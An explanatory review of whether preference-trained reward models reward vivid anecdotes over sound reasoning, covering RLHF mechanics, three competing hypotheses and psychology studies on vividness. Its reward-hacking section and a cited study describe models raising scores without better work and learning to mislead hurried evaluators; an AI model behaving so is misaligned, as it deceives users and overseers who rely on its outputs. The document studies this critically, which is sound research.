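# Do Reward Models Favor Vivid Illustration over Sound Argument?

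## How preference training scores an answer, and what makes an argument good

A large language model produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing. This makes it fluent, but it may still continue a question with stray web text instead of answering. So developers train it further, and much of this training relies on judgements of which of two answers is better. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices and scores each answer, and developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

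People choose one answer over another for many reasons, which may include a well-placed story as well as good reasoning. If reward models give higher scores to answers with stories, regardless of the reasoning, training will push models toward answers that are pleasant to read but poorly argued. Researchers disagree about whether this happens, and their disagreement depends on how the score is produced and what counts as a good argument.

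*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for later work. The OpenAI team hired 40 contractors, who first wrote sample answers for the language model GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model on such rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Finally, GPT-3 wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. The contractors preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

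Preference training is now one of several training stages. A program can often check the final answer in mathematics and code, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how developers train directly on such checks. Developers still depend on somebody's judgement of quality for questions that no program can check, such as whether a city ought to lower its speed limit.

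### From comparisons to a score

Preference training asks people to compare two outputs instead of giving each a mark out of ten because, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), people use a marking scale inconsistently. Comparing is also easier than writing. A reader can often tell which of two poems is better without being able to write either.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 comparisons published by the chip maker NVIDIA and made by more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. For each prompt, two different language models wrote one answer each. Three to five people, working separately, then rated the pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and justified their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web but could not use a language model. The team kept the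 three judgements that were closest together and averaged them, but discarded the pair if those three differed by more than two points.

Developers commonly discard the strength of the preference afterwards and keep only the preference label, which records which answer won and which lost. Lambert points out that the winner may still be incorrect, since it only had to be better than the other answer. Annotators also sometimes disagree about which answer is better. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers agreed with each other on 72% of the comparisons in the training data, while choosing at random would give 50%.

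The label also leaves out the reason for the choice. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert invents an example in which one answer is just "Paris" and the other adds a date and the Eiffel Tower. The annotator picks the fuller one, and the label is the same whether the annotator valued the extra facts or simply favored length. Annotators' written justifications help only somewhat. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), an earlier NVIDIA dataset, had instructions to attend to substance, and when a language model sorted their justifications, it found stylistic factors in just 5.9% of them. That is encouraging, but a story can sway a reader who never mentions it, and standard reward-model training ignores the justifications anyway.

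To turn labels into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let A and B be any two answers to the same prompt, and r(A) and r(B) their rewards. Then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50%. A reward gap of 1 in A's favor gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%, so the model predicts that A will win about 73 comparisons in 100. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to every reward doesn't change it, and a reward of 4 can't be interpreted without another reward to compare it with.

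The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the end of the answer into one number. In training, it scores the winner and loser of each pair, and the penalty is −log of the probability it gave to the actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the winner scores one point above the loser and 1.31 if it scores one point below. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average penalty. *WildReward* (2026) still describes using preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula as standard practice, though *IRPM* (2026) discusses generative reward models, which judge answers by producing text, alongside these scalar ones.

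This procedure doesn't distinguish between the reasons an answer wins. If illustrated answers win more often in the data, the reward model can lower its penalty by giving higher scores for illustration. This works equally well whether the illustrations swayed the annotators or merely tended to appear in answers that were also better reasoned.

### From a score to a changed model

During reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make higher-scoring answers more likely. Developers subtract a penalty from the score for drifting too far from the starting model, because the scores are least reliable on answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

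Lambert derives where this process would end if it ran to perfection. The new probability of each answer is proportional to

(original probability) × e^(reward / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. The formula shows how a slight lean in the labels could become a pronounced habit. Imagine a reward model that gives illustrated answers 0.1 points more than plain ones of equal merit. In a single comparison that gap amounts to a 52.5% preference, which hardly differs from a coin toss. With β at 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of the illustrated answer over the plain one by 2.7. With β at 0.05 it multiplies them by 7.4. Real training only approximates this optimum, so the figures show the direction of the pressure more than its size.

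Preferences can also shape a language model's output without changing its parameters. In best-of-n sampling, the model generates n answers to a prompt, and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest.

Direct training on preference pairs, mainly through direct preference optimization (DPO), does not use a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. This still fits a reward implicitly from the same labels, so the trained model can pick up any bias in them.

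An LLM judge is a language model that developers prompt to compare or grade answers, in place of a human annotator or a model trained to output a reward. One influential prompt for such judges, which Lambert reprints, lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail among the factors to consider, but not whether the conclusion follows from the reasons.

### Reward hacking

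A reward is a proxy for quality, and optimizing for high reward tends to find cases where the two differ. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what its designers wanted it to measure. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) works through a small example. A language model answers a prompt in one of three ways. It gives a good answer 49% of the time, a middling one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. But the reward model wrongly favors some feature that the bad answer has a lot of, so it assigns rewards of 0.62 to the good answer, 0.48 to the middling one and 0.64 to the bad one. This reward looks fine on ordinary outputs, because the good answer beats the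 middling one and the bad one hardly ever appears. Best-of-n sampling gives the following averages.

| Answers generated (n) | Average reward of the answer kept | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The reward rises with each row of the table. Quality rises at first, because the good answer nearly always appears within four draws. It then falls, because a hundred draws usually include the bad answer too, which is selected whenever it appears. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses "overoptimization" to mean the point where optimizing the score further starts to hurt the real objective, and examines it in both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning.

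Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a flawed reward might give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. The fabrication may also be much easier to produce. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) describes a working system for finding defects. A change to the system's instructions raised the share of its explanations that passed an LLM judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new instructions used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before. This case involved wording rather than anecdotes, and the model was not retrained, but it shows that an explanation's score can rise substantially without the underlying work improving.

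### Illustration and argument

Vivid illustration is concrete, easily pictured material, such as an example, an anecdote, an analogy or a sensory detail. Argument structure is the way an argument's premises, inferences and conclusion fit together.

A deductive argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. "All buses are blue, this is a bus, so this is blue" is valid but unsound in most cities, where some buses are other colors. Most practical advice is non-deductive, meaning its premises make the conclusion likely but don't guarantee it. A good argument of this kind is best described as "well supported".

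An example can decorate an argument, make it easier to understand, or provide evidence for it. Suppose an essay in favor of lower speed limits opens on a wet street at dusk. This scene is decoration, because the argument would lose nothing without it. Later, the writer compares being hit at 50 km/h to a fall from about ten metres, and being hit at 30 km/h to a fall from three and a half. The comparison restates the physics and adds no premise, but it helps many readers grasp for the first time how steeply the danger grows with speed. The writer then answers an opponent's claim that a lower limit always slows the buses by naming one route whose journey times did not change after the limit was lowered. This example is evidence because, if the report is true, it refutes the claim, just as the number 2 refutes the claim that every prime number is odd.

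The same bus route would be weak evidence that buses generally run on time. Whoever picked it may have picked an unusual one, and we would need to check many routes to know what is typical. The strength of an example therefore depends on the claim being argued, so a scoring method that always adds or always deducts points for examples will misjudge some arguments.

### Four answers to one question

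Each of the four answers below is a yes to the question "Should a city cut its speed limit to 30 km/h?" and is 60 to 70 words long. The argument is sound in only two of them. One sound answer and one unsound answer include a scene. Italics mark the step that fails in each unsound argument.

| Answer | Reasoning | Presentation | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good | Plain | Yes, on streets that cars share with people on foot. A car at 30 km/h needs less distance to stop than a car at 50, and it carries little more than a third of the energy into a collision. If most drivers comply, crashes will be rarer and less severe. Journeys will take somewhat longer, a cost worth paying for fewer deaths. |
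| B | Good | Illustrated | Yes, on streets that cars share with people on foot. Picture a girl chasing a red ball off the kerb. A car at 30 km/h stops sooner than one at 50, and if it still hits her, it carries little more than a third of the energy. If most drivers comply, crashes will be rarer and less severe. Getting home slightly late is worth that. |
| C | Bad | Plain | Yes, on streets that cars share with people on foot. Drivers who ignore the speed limit cause most of the serious crashes there. A city that wants fewer deaths must deal with these drivers. *Cut the limit to 30 km/h and they will slow to 30*, so serious crashes will become rare. Journeys will take somewhat longer, a cost worth paying for fewer deaths. |
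| D | Bad | Illustrated | Yes, on streets that cars share with people on foot. Picture the man who roars past the school gate at 80 while parents pull children off the kerb. Drivers like him, who ignore the limit, cause most of the serious crashes. *Cut the limit to 30 km/h and he will roll past at 30*, so serious crashes will become rare. Getting home slightly late is worth that. |

A and B are both based on the fact that a moving car's energy grows with the square of its speed, so a car at 30 has 36% of the energy it has at 50. In both, the benefit also depends on drivers complying, which is the policy's weak point.

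C's conclusion does not follow from its premise, even if the premise is true. The premise is about drivers who ignore the limit, and a lower limit gives them no new reason to obey. D has the same flaw. Its scene should make the flaw easier to spot, because a man who drives 80 past a school has already shown that he pays little attention to speed signs. But the scene also shows him driving past at 30, and a reader may accept that picture without asking what made him slow down.

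The scenes in B and D are deliberately imaginary. A true story would add a little anecdotal evidence, which would change the argument as well as the presentation.

A reward model that scores B above A may be scoring correctly, because the girl and the ball show why stopping distance matters. The damaging result would be D above A, where a scene outweighs a broken inference. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reward model adds 1 point for reasoning that holds and 1.2 points for a scene. It ranks B first and C last, and it gives A a 73% chance of being preferred to C. Yet D scores 0.2 points more than A. That gap predicts that human readers would prefer D only 55% of the time, but best-of-n sampling from a pool of just those two answers would return D every time.

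## Three views of what preference training rewards

Whether a reward model would rank D above A depends partly on why people prefer illustrated answers, if they do. Three explanations are plausible. Each goes further than the published research closest to it, because most of that research is about style in general rather than anecdotes.

### The vividness view

1. Annotators compare answers with limited time and effort.
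2. A vivid scene is easy to follow and makes the answer around it feel convincing, whereas checking whether a conclusion follows is hard work.
3. So annotators often choose the more vivid answer, even when its reasoning is worse.
4. A reward model learns to predict these choices, whatever the reasons for them, so it scores vivid answers higher.
5. Further training makes high-scoring answers more common.
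6. Therefore, preference training produces language models that illustrate more and reason no better, or even worse.

Steps 4 and 5 describe how the training works, so the dispute is about the first three.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) argue that annotators look for shortcuts, and so tend to judge an answer by superficial properties instead of those that take effort to check, such as factual accuracy. The superficial properties they name are fluency and linguistic complexity. Their experiments varied how assertive and complex the answers were, but not whether they told a story.

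*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence about effort. The study blurred the text of each answer so that annotators had to uncover it with the mouse. Annotators disproportionately skipped the later parts of answers, possibly to save effort, but in 54% of trials they also went back to something they had already read. Skipping doesn't clearly favor stories, because someone who skips the end of an answer may miss the step where the argument fails or the anecdote.

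*For Example*, by the political scientist Dryzek (2024), bears on whether vivid material convinces people. It discusses an article arguing that a leader's domestic decisions affect how resolute foreign leaders think he is. The article supports this with a formal model and an experiment, but it opens with Ronald Reagan firing 11,345 striking air traffic controllers in 1981, which supposedly impressed the Soviet Union. The evidence for that is thin: the opinions of a Reagan appointee and a sympathetic columnist, and a second-hand report from an aide. Dryzek suspects that readers may still remember the story better than the model or the experiment. He also warns that vivid examples can mislead people about how common something is, but he supports this with only a few more examples.

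Anecdotes are also hard to argue with. ICAR's *Example*, a dictionary entry from a French language-research laboratory, describes someone who goes camping, meets a badly behaved iPhone owner and concludes that iPhone owners are obnoxious. A listener can hardly deny what happened on the trip. The proper reply is that one owner is weak evidence about the rest. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard name for this mistake, hasty generalization, and illustrates it with a person who decides that all dogs are vicious after a neighbor's dog bites. Spotting the mistake requires examining the inference rather than the story, which a hurried annotator may not do.

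The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that annotators choose the answer they find more convincing. They usually judge which answer is more helpful, not which one changed their mind, and the two answers often reach the same conclusion. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, report that training made answers more convincing to hurried evaluators without making them more correct, but they did not study anecdotes.

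### The by-product view

1. Researchers who look for biases in human ratings and reward models keep finding the same few, toward length, formatting, confidence and agreement with the user.
2. Illustration tends to come with some of these. An example adds words, and a writer who can describe a specific case sounds sure of the subject.
3. So a reward model that favors length and confidence will give illustrated answers higher scores on average, even if it attaches no value to illustration.
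4. Among answers that match in length, formatting and tone, illustrated ones have little or no advantage.
5. Therefore, the apparent preference for illustration is a by-product of other preferences.

Plenty of evidence supports the first premise. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed ratings from 1,396 people who had first said what they valued in an answer. Length, formatting and refusal language were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text-based measures of the qualities people said they wanted.

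*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models' preferences for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and suggested how each might arise. For example, longer answers tend to be more comprehensive, so a model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. Vague statements are harder to prove wrong, so annotators may penalize them less. The preference for vagueness counts somewhat against the vividness view, because a reward model that favors vague answers would, if anything, disfavor anecdotes, which are highly specific.

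*RewardExplainer* (2026) also lists shortcuts that might earn reward without a matching improvement in substance. They include unnecessary length, redundancy, formatting, prestige language, confidence and validation, but not anecdotes. That omission proves little, because researchers may have found the biases that were easiest to measure, and a program can count words and bullet points far more easily than it can recognize an anecdote.

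The fourth premise carries most of the weight, and it is difficult to test because length and content are hard to separate. *JudgmentBench* (2026) shows the problem. Its researchers built pairs of outputs in which one was meant to be better, and the better one was also longer in 99.3% of the human comparisons. So they reversed the lengths and had annotators judge the pairs again. If Q is the pull of quality and L the pull of length, the share of annotators choosing the better output is

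0.5 + Q + L when it is longer, and 0.5 + Q − L when it is shorter.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the share falls from 70% to 60%. L is half the drop, or 5 percentage points, which leaves 15 points for Q. But *JudgmentBench* cautions that L may not be pure length bias, since longer outputs may contain more useful analysis and rewriting an output to a set length can change its quality. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) likewise attributes part of the advantage of longer answers to the extra information they contain.

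Some of the extra content in longer answers is examples. An editor who shortens an answer may well cut the example first, so a preference for the longer version could be a preference for the example rather than for length. This can't be the whole explanation, because *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that, in a comparison of clinical answers, the preferred answers were systematically longer but not correspondingly better on the qualities that matter for safety.

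### The evidence view

1. A good answer helps readers understand a claim and gives them reason to believe it if it is true.
2. Examples often help readers understand.
3. Examples are often evidence.
4. Annotators favor illustrated answers mainly when the examples do one of these two jobs.
5. Therefore, a higher score for illustrated answers is mostly a reward for quality, and removing it would make answers worse.

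Despite those warnings, Dryzek also provides much of the case for premises 2 and 3. He says examples can clarify a point, teach something new, persuade, show that a point applies widely, challenge a claim, or help the author think. A verified example proves at least that something is possible. He adds that a writer who gives no example may have been unable to think of one, which can be a sign of a deeper problem.

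ICAR's entry cites a related distinction from the rhetoricians Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca. An example helps establish a rule, while an illustration strengthens people's commitment to a rule they already accept by making it clearer and more present to the mind. Neither Dryzek nor ICAR writes about language models or addresses premise 4.

### Argument from example

Philosophers of argument have worked out when an example is good evidence. Douglas Walton and others catalogued common patterns of everyday reasoning, which they call argumentation schemes. Walton and Macagno (2015), in *A classification system for argumentation schemes*, explain that each scheme has critical questions for testing its weak points. The support that such an argument gives its conclusion is defeasible, meaning that further information can defeat it.

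*Evidence, Proofs, and Derivations* (Aberdein, 2019) sets out the scheme for argument from example, which reasons that because a particular case has both property F and property G, whatever has F generally also has G. Suppose an answer argues that lower speed limits reduce serious injuries because one town cut its limit to 30 km/h and its serious injuries fell by a third. The scheme includes five critical questions for testing such an argument.

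1. *Is the premise true?* The town may not have cut its limit, or injuries may not have fallen. A language model could even have invented the town.
2. *Does the example support the generalization?* If the injuries fell mainly on roads that kept their old limit, it does not.
3. *Is the example typical?* The streets may be so narrow that few drivers ever went faster than 30.
4. *How strong is the generalization?* One town may be enough to show that a lower limit can work, but not that it always does.
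5. *Do special circumstances weaken it?* The town may have opened a bypass in the same year.

How typical an example is matters more for some properties than for others. ICAR points out that you can learn how many wings birds have by looking at any bird, but you can't learn the average weight of pigeons by weighing one. Unusual examples can mislead experts too. In 1911 the paleontologist Marcellin Boule began publishing a study of a Neanderthal skeleton, which he described as a stooped brute with dragging feet. Arthritis had deformed the skeleton, but his description shaped popular ideas of Neanderthals for more than thirty years.

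An argument is therefore not good just because it has the form of an argument from example. According to *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning* (1998), such an argument is meant only to shift the burden of proof, so that a doubter has to explain why the town is unusual. Lumer, in *Walton's Argumentation Schemes*, objects that many of the schemes are fallacious if the purpose of arguing is to reach true beliefs. The objection has some force here, since the hasty conclusion about dogs fits the scheme. It differs from a good argument in how it fares on the critical questions.

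This theory supports the evidence view's third premise but makes its fourth harder to defend. An annotator can't tell from the answer alone whether the town is real, is typical or has a new bypass. Annotators who don't already know or look it up may reward an example that merely resembles evidence. *Critical Questions Generation* (2024) turns such questions into templates to be filled in for each argument, which makes them easier to ask but doesn't supply the answers.

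Still, argument from example is an ordinary way to give reasons. Walton and Macagno cite a study of about 660 arguments, from sources such as newspapers and court cases, in which it was one of the five most common schemes. Together, those five made up 61% of the schemes annotators identified.

### Where the views disagree

The three views make different predictions on five points. Each could also be right for different topics or annotators, since an annotator who knows traffic engineering can check a claim about bypasses that others have to take on trust.

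| Question | Vividness view | By-product view | Evidence view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does illustration sway readers? | Yes, even when the reasoning is bad | Little, once length and tone are equal | Yes, mainly when it explains or supports the claim |
| Do labels favor it at equal length? | Yes | No | Yes, if the examples are apt |
| Do reward models add a bias of their own? | They needn't, since they can copy the annotators' bias | Perhaps, but toward length, formatting or confidence | No, they learn to value useful examples |
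| Do reward models detect broken reasoning? | Poorly, and worse when the answer is vivid | Perhaps poorly, but equally so in vivid and plain answers | Well enough that a scene does not rescue a bad argument |
| Does optimization make matters worse? | Yes, with more stories and weaker reasoning | Yes, but mainly through longer, more formatted and more confident answers | Not in general, since better examples raise both reward and quality |

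The three views predict different results for the speed-limit answers. On the vividness view, D may well beat A. On the by-product view, A should roughly tie with B, and C with D, because all four answers are about the same length and none uses a list. On the evidence view, B should beat A because B's scene helps to explain the argument, but D should score no higher than C because D's scene does not.

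## Do anecdotes and vivid detail sway human readers?

The vividness view depends on the idea that vivid information influences people's inferences and behavior more than pallid, abstract information does. Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross argued for this idea in 1980. They counted information as vivid if it was concrete, emotionally interesting and close to the reader in time, in space or through the senses. Many advertisers and health campaigners share the belief, but decades of psychology experiments support it less strongly than they might expect.

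Two years later Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory studies and concluded that the effect was "weak if existent at all". Blondé and Girandola's *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (2016) quotes this conclusion and reports that Taylor and Thompson blamed the mixed results on imprecise and inconsistent ways of making a message vivid. Smith and Shaffer's *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing* (2000) gives the example of studies that compared audiovisual messages with printed ones, which differ in much more than vividness. It also describes a rival explanation, that vivid messages may have an advantage only when other things compete for people's attention, as they rarely do in a laboratory.

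Taylor and Thompson returned to the subject in 1988 with Rebecca Collins and Joanne Wood. According to Blondé and Girandola, the four ran two experiments in which people thought vivid messages were more persuasive, but the messages did not change their attitudes any more than plain ones did. The four suggested that the vividness effect might be an illusion. An effect that exists only in people's impressions could still show up in the preference labels used for training. The evidence for the illusion is thin, though, because the study's entry in Blondé and Girandola's collection has only 33 participants.

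### The size of the effect

Blondé and Girandola combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants in total. Each experiment randomly assigned people to a vivid or a plain version of a message, then measured their attitude, their intention to act, or both. On average, the vivid version made attitudes more favorable by 0.31 standard deviations (d) across 37 experiments and strengthened intentions by 0.39 across 23. Without the outliers, the effects fell to 0.17 and 0.22.

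If attitudes follow a bell curve, a d of 0.17 means that a randomly chosen reader of the vivid version has a more favorable attitude than a randomly chosen reader of the plain version about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. With a d of 0.31, the figure is 59%.

Even these modest averages may be too high. Blondé and Girandola dropped 30 of the 57 eligible articles because they could not get the full text or the necessary numbers. They also left out non-significant results reported without averages, which are the ones most likely to show no effect. Their plots of the results were lopsided, which can happen when small studies that find nothing go unpublished. They concluded that publication bias was unlikely, which seems generous given that a formal test for this lopsidedness fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07 for attitudes).

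The averages also combine very different kinds of vivid material, including photographs in place of scientific diagrams, sound effects in radio advertisements, and concrete words in place of abstract ones. Effects on attitude ranged from −0.46 to 1.82. Experiments that used personal testimonials found larger effects on intention than the others did. This is weak evidence of a special role for anecdotes, because there were only five such experiments, and one of them, a Dutch experiment, had an effect of 2.22, the largest in the collection.

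A negative effect of vividness isn't necessarily due to chance. Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, note that vividness often has no effect on attitudes but can also make them more or less favorable. As Blondé and Girandola summarize their explanation, vividness strengthens whatever impression the information would have made anyway, so a vivid account of a product's faults makes people like the product less. On this theory, a vivid answer with an obviously silly argument might do worse than a plain answer with the same argument.

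### Stories against statistics

A second group of studies compares anecdotes with statistics. This is a harder test of readers' judgment, because a reader who has both should normally trust the statistics, which summarize many cases.

*When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 61 papers and found that whether anecdotes or statistics are more persuasive depends on how emotionally engaged the reader is. Anecdotes are more persuasive when the threat is severe, the issue concerns health, or the reader is personally affected, and statistics are more persuasive under the opposite conditions.

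In an earlier working paper, *Involved but Inaccurate*, three of the same researchers (Freling, Saini and Yang, 2014) asked 293 people to choose between two car insurance policies for a long trip abroad. One policy had better customer satisfaction ratings, while a work colleague's personal experience favored the other. The researchers varied how involved people were in the decision and whether that involvement came from feeling vulnerable. More involved people relied less on the anecdote, unless they also felt vulnerable, in which case they relied on it more. This suggests that anecdotes can sway people even when they care about the answer.

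Other reviews disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. *Impact of Narratives on Persuasion in Health Communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li) combined 25 studies with 9,330 participants and found a correlation of just 0.063 between narratives and persuasion, or a d of about 0.13. Audio and video narratives had significant effects, but printed ones did not. But another meta-analysis, *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (2025), found that narratives significantly increased people's sense of risk and intention to act, and the effect of statistics depended more on circumstances.

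An experiment on risk helps to explain the difference. In *The narrative bias revisited*, Betsch, Haase and colleagues (2015) gave people both a statistic and stories of single cases. The stories had the strongest effect when people judged the risk on a scale without numbers, and those judgments also best predicted what people intended to do. For example, a patient who knows that a drug harms one person in a thousand may, after reading about one of those people, still give that number but now call the risk high. A preference label is closer to this verbal judgment than to the number because it records an overall impression.

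### Whether the detail fits the argument

In *Vividness can undermine the persuasiveness of messages*, Frey and Eagly (1993) presented messages on two social issues to people who seemed to come across them by chance. The vivid messages used colorful language, picturesque examples and provocative metaphors. They were less memorable and less persuasive than the plain ones, apparently because these features distracted people from the message.

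Smith and Shaffer suspected that the particular images caused the trouble. One message argued that airlines should not publicize terrorist threats, because publicity gives terrorists what they want. The vivid version called the terrorists "foaming martyrs". A reader who pictures a foaming martyr on the plane would probably want to be told about the threat, so the image works against the conclusion.

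They tested this idea in two experiments. The first gave 45 students a message about smoking, drinking and weight, then asked them to recall its arguments a few minutes later. The plain version noted that alcohol slows reactions and makes accidents more likely. A version with fitting imagery mentioned "bloody, bone-crushing accidents", while a version with ill-fitting imagery described reactions slowing to a snail's pace. Students recalled an average of 6.5 arguments from the version with fitting imagery and 4.2 from each of the others.

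This somewhat supports the evidence view's claim that illustration helps readers, at least if they need to remember an argument before they can use it. Details that merely decorated the message didn't improve recall. They didn't harm it either, contrary to Frey and Eagly's result, but Smith and Shaffer point out that the health arguments may have been too familiar to forget. The experiment was also small, and recalling an argument is not the same as understanding it or noticing that it is bad.

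The second experiment is more useful here because it varied vividness and argument quality independently. Smith and Shaffer gave 288 students one minute to read a message against publicizing terrorist threats. Half read strong arguments and half read weak ones, such as that panicked passengers might be sick on the airport carpet. Each set of arguments came in three versions, one plain, one with ill-fitting images and one with fitting images, which included a "zit-faced Bozo" making prank calls. The table gives average attitudes on a scale from 1 to 9, where higher scores mean more agreement with the message.

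| Arguments | Plain | Ill-fitting images | Fitting images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 5.75 | 5.27 | 6.49 |
| Weak | 3.67 | 4.08 | 3.90 |
| Difference | 2.08 | 1.19 | 2.59 |

The plain message with strong arguments persuaded readers far more than either vivid message with weak ones. This is the closest available counterpart to comparing speed-limit answers A and D, and it goes against the vividness view. Vividness changed attitudes by at most 0.74 points, while argument quality changed them by 2.08 points even in the plain version.

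Fitting images made readers more sensitive to argument quality. They increased agreement with the strong arguments considerably and with the weak ones only slightly. Ill-fitting images tended to make readers less sensitive, reducing the gap between strong and weak arguments to 1.19 points. The difference between the two vivid versions is statistically clear. Whether ill-fitting images were worse than no images is less clear, because Smith and Shaffer report that difference as non-significant in their text but mark it as significant in their table.

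The results also seemed to depend on the reader. Smith and Shaffer used a questionnaire to divide students by need for cognition, meaning how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Students who scored high distinguished strong arguments from weak ones regardless of the images. Among those who scored low, argument quality made no detectable difference when the images were ill-fitting. The difference between the two groups just missed statistical significance, so this pattern needs replication. If it is real, unmotivated readers are the ones at risk, and the vividness view describes annotators as unmotivated.

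A scene might still persuade readers to accept an argument like D's, for two reasons. First, a reader could see immediately that a soiled carpet is a laughable reason to keep quiet about a bomb, but could overlook the missing step in D's reasoning. Second, D's scene is about speeding, so it appears to fit the argument, and a quick reader may not ask whether it supports the inference.

Across 31 experiments, Blondé and Girandola found that vividness had about the same effect on attitudes whether or not it matched the arguments. But the experiments they compared differed in many other ways, and they measured only whether vividness made messages more persuasive overall. An image that helps a strong argument and does little for a weak one may have a small average effect while greatly improving readers' judgment. Smith and Shaffer's randomized comparison is therefore better evidence on whether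 the match matters, although it covers only one topic.

### Can emotion hide a fallacy?

Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, studied whether emotional writing makes people worse at spotting faulty inferences. They took 200 short fallacious arguments from teaching websites, including hasty generalizations, personal attacks and circular arguments. Four language models rewrote these into 800 emotional versions without changing the reasoning, by adding an anecdote, a mental picture or emotionally loaded words. For example, one argument claimed that ferrets must be wonderful pets because more and more people keep them, and a model added a line inviting readers to picture them darting playfully around the room.

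Three people read each argument, named its fallacy or chose "none", and rated how convincing the argument was from 1 to 5. The researchers scored the fallacy labels with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when people find each type of fallacy and don't see it where it is absent. They report convincingness in standard deviations from the average.

| Version | Fallacy detection (F1) | Convincingness |
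|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.563 | −0.03 |
| Mental picture | 0.505 | 0.01 |
| Loaded words | 0.473 | −0.07 |
| Anecdote | 0.468 | 0.10 |

Anecdotes had the lowest detection and the highest convincingness, as the vividness view would predict. Detection fell by 17%, but convincingness rose by only about an eighth of a standard deviation. Readers found nearly all of these arguments poor, including the anecdotes, and gave them an average rating of 1.67 out of 5.

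Length doesn't seem to explain the drop in detection scores. Chen and colleagues found that emotional versions with more added text tended to have better scores, perhaps because the models had left the original fallacy intact and added text around it. Loaded words added the least text but lowered scores almost as much as anecdotes did.

Some of the apparent damage may come from the scoring. Suppose an argument appeals to a belief's popularity, and a model adds a personal experience as further support. A reader who now calls it a hasty generalization has found a real flaw but is marked wrong, because the official answer is still an appeal to popularity. The rewriting also didn't always preserve the original reasoning. In a separate check of 200 rewritten arguments, 89% kept it, though that sample included a fourth technique that the team later dropped.

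Asking whether readers saw any fallacy at all avoids most of this problem. The share of arguments that readers recognized as fallacious fell from about 91% to 86%. This small fall may account for the entire rise in convincingness. Readers rated arguments about one standard deviation more convincing when they saw no fallacy in them, so if they miss the fallacy in five more arguments per hundred, the average rating should rise by about 0.05 standard deviations. The actual rise across all the emotional versions was 0.04. This rough calculation suggests that emotional writing makes bad arguments more convincing mainly by making their fallacies harder to notice.

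The experiment can't show whether readers became less able to tell good arguments from bad. Every argument in it was fallacious, so a reader who became more lenient would get the same lower score as one who became confused. Including sound arguments would distinguish the two, because a more lenient reader would score higher on those.

Readers' F1 score also varied with their own feelings. It was 0.528 when they reported enjoyment, 0.437 when they reported no emotion, 0.337 for sadness and 0.283 for fear. Readers rated arguments as more convincing when they reported any of these three emotions. This part of the study is correlational, and people may have felt more fear because they failed to see through a frightening argument. Still, an amusing anecdote and an alarming one may affect a reader's judgment quite differently.

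People sometimes acknowledge that emotion influences them. Chen and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Ivan Habernal and Iryna Gurevych of how annotators explained their judgments about which arguments were convincing, and emotion was among the factors. Such explanations, like the written justifications in preference datasets, can't show how much emotion mattered.

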